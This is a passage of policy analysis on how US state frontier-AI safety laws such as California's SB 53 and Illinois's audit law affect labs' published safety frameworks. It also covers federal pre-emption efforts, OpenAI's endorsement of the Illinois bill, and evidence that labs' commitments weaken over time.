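The wording of the labs' documents provides better public evidence. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, found that Anthropic's compliance framework promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The promise follows SB 53 almost word for word, so the statute very probably caused it. But the promise concerns documentation, and a lab can make it without doing any extra testing.

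### Can differences between labs isolate the effect?

One way to estimate the law's effect is to compare labs that already had full frameworks with labs that had thin ones, since the law should have changed the second group more. Suppose reviewers count the specific, checkable promises in each framework. After the law takes effect, one lab goes from 40 promises to 42, and another goes from 5 to 15. A simple estimate would credit the law with eight added promises, which is the second lab's gain of ten minus the first lab's gain of two.

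This estimate assumes that both labs would have added the same number of promises without SB 53. But a lab with a thin framework could easily have caught up by copying its rivals, and the EU Code also pushed it to add promises. SB 53 covers the lab with the fuller framework too, so that lab is not an example of what happens without the law. The comparison can show whether labs are becoming more alike, but not what is causing it.

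xAI is probably the most informative case. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, gave it as an example of a lab that SB 53 would compel to be more open, in contrast to labs such as Anthropic that already published detailed safety documents. Zhu found that xAI had published five versions of its framework without publicly explaining any of the four revisions. If xAI began to explain its revisions after SB 53 took effect, that would be fairly good evidence of the law's influence.

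A second approach is to compare companies that signed the EU Code with those that did not. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, rejecting those on transparency and copyright. For safety testing, xAI therefore counts as a signatory, and the comparison is between Meta and everyone else.

Meta did not sign the Code, so if it adopted a practice that both SB 53 and the Code require, SB 53 would be a more likely explanation, though the AI Act itself still applies to Meta in Europe. If Meta did not adopt the practice, the cause might be something particular to Meta, and a comparison with only one non-signatory cannot average out such differences. Zhu compared eight revisions by several companies and still could not tell whether an eight-point gap between two styles of announcement was due to chance.

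Research on data-breach notices and on caps on damages could compare states that changed their laws at different times. The effects of state AI laws are harder to study this way because a lab normally writes one framework for the whole country. The laws also cover any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), so no major lab is left for comparison. New York's law will add little evidence when it takes effect in January 2027, because labs will already be doing most of what it requires under California's law.

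A lab that expected a law might have acted before it passed, so comparing 2025 with 2026 could miss part of the law's effect. More than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). That year, the Seoul promise came due in February, the EU was finishing its Code, and California legislators were debating SB 53.

The effect of Illinois's audit requirement should be easier to study, because no other rule appears to require an American frontier lab to hire an outsider to check whether it follows its own framework. If several labs commission their first such audits in 2028, the Illinois law will be the obvious explanation.

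### Could federal law displace the state laws?

Federal pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would remove whatever effect the state laws have. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to identify such laws, according to Axios.

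A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. For a year, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House legislative proposal and a draft policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). None of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to pre-empt state AI laws.

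The Justice Department appears not to have sued over any of the three frontier laws by early December. In court, it has so far opposed other kinds of state law. It joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April. In August, it supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Its objection that Colorado's act would "force AI models to produce false results" is hard to apply to a law that only makes labs publish and follow their own safety rules. A lab could still argue that compulsory publication violates its freedom of speech.

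Congress could pre-empt the laws, and its members have tried several times. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican leaders were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

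The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the frontier laws. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set only a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

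A Senate draft under negotiation in September would override state AI laws, but it would also create a federal duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Labs would then face the kind of duty that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

| Federal move | What it could do to the three frontier laws | Status in early December 2026 |
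|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Nothing directly; it tells agencies to oppose state AI laws | In force |
| AI Litigation Task Force | Ask courts to block them | No known case against any of the three |
| FTC policy statement | Support an argument that federal law overrides some state AI rules, such as Colorado's | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | As introduced, bar new duties like theirs; as revised, let stronger state laws stand | Not passed; revised text unpublished |
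| Senate draft | Override them and create a federal duty of care | Not passed; no text published by mid-September |

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a simple ban on state AI laws less likely. Lawsuits over chatbot harm are also less likely to be preempted than it might appear from the table, because the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable law and protections for minors.

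### Does the uncertainty weaken the laws?

A lab that expects Congress to cancel a duty has a reason to put off preparing for it. Suppose preparing early for the Illinois audit costs $4 million, while waiting until the last minute costs $6 million if the law survives and nothing if it doesn't. If the lab thinks the law has a 50 percent chance of surviving, waiting costs $3 million on average, so it waits. It prepares early only if it thinks that chance is more than two-thirds.

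Uncertainty should therefore matter most for expensive duties that will not take effect for some time. It gives labs little reason to ignore SB 53, which is in force and mostly requires documents they have already written.

The federal campaign may have affected legislators more than labs. Colorado replaced its duty of care before any court had ruled on it, though the governor and local businesses also had their own objections. Other states still passed new laws despite the threats. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to, and Illinois passed its frontier law with almost no opposition in either chamber.

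The three frontier laws are similar, which also reduces the uncertainty. Crowell & Moring advises developers to build a single compliance programme for all three states. Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill with the same thresholds, and CSIS recommends using the states' laws as a model for a federal one. If Congress pre-empted the state laws by copying them, a lab that had prepared for California's law would have wasted little effort.

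### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Tran, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. Less than a year later, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. It described the three states as the start of a "de facto national framework" and called the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI published its own Frontier Governance Framework the same week Illinois legislators passed the bill.

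OpenAI had good commercial reasons to endorse the bill. One set of rules costs less to follow than fifty, and OpenAI already had the staff and documents to comply. Its support may also have encouraged other states to copy a fairly mild law instead of writing a stricter one. But OpenAI did not simply support the weakest version, because the bill made audits compulsory, which neither California nor New York had managed to do.

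### Is codifying existing practice worth anything?

Sceptics can argue that labs support these laws because they require little that is new. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice passed. For example, California's SB 1047 included a requirement that developers be able to shut models down, which later bills dropped. In SB 53, California's legislature stated that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. It justified the law by saying that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient", in a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases.

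CSIS doubts that either side simply copied the other. It describes a "coevolution" in which the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups advised legislators in several places at once. The practice that legislators codified was also unsettled. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the expert group Governor Newsom convened after his veto, found that AI companies had not yet agreed on norms for transparency.

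Defenders of state laws reply that a law can matter by stopping labs from doing less. Suppose a lab's framework contains 50 promises, and competition would cut them to 35 without a law but only to 45 with one. The law would have saved ten promises, but it would look like a failure to someone comparing the framework before and after, because five promises had disappeared.

There is evidence that frameworks weaken over time. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact figure is uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person checked it independently. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. However, several developers added sections on manipulation and misalignment to their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International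 AI Safety Report 2026*.

SB 53 only partly prevents this kind of retreat. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a lab can discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". The law should discourage a lab from quietly skipping a test the week before a release, but it would not stop a lab that was willing to abandon the test openly and explain why.

Even the explanation may not show what changed. In Zhu's study, developers' own accounts failed to clearly identify 64 percent of material changes, including 70 percent of those that weakened commitments and 52 percent of those that strengthened them. SB 53 requires a justification but not a list of what changed. Anthropic publishes a list for its compliance framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them. Zhu recommends that legislators require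 a full list of changes, which would take labs very little effort.

Codifying existing practice could also achieve much more if legislators chose the best practice in each area. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted its rivals' strongest commitment on every criterion. Legislators could take each of these commitments from an existing company framework.
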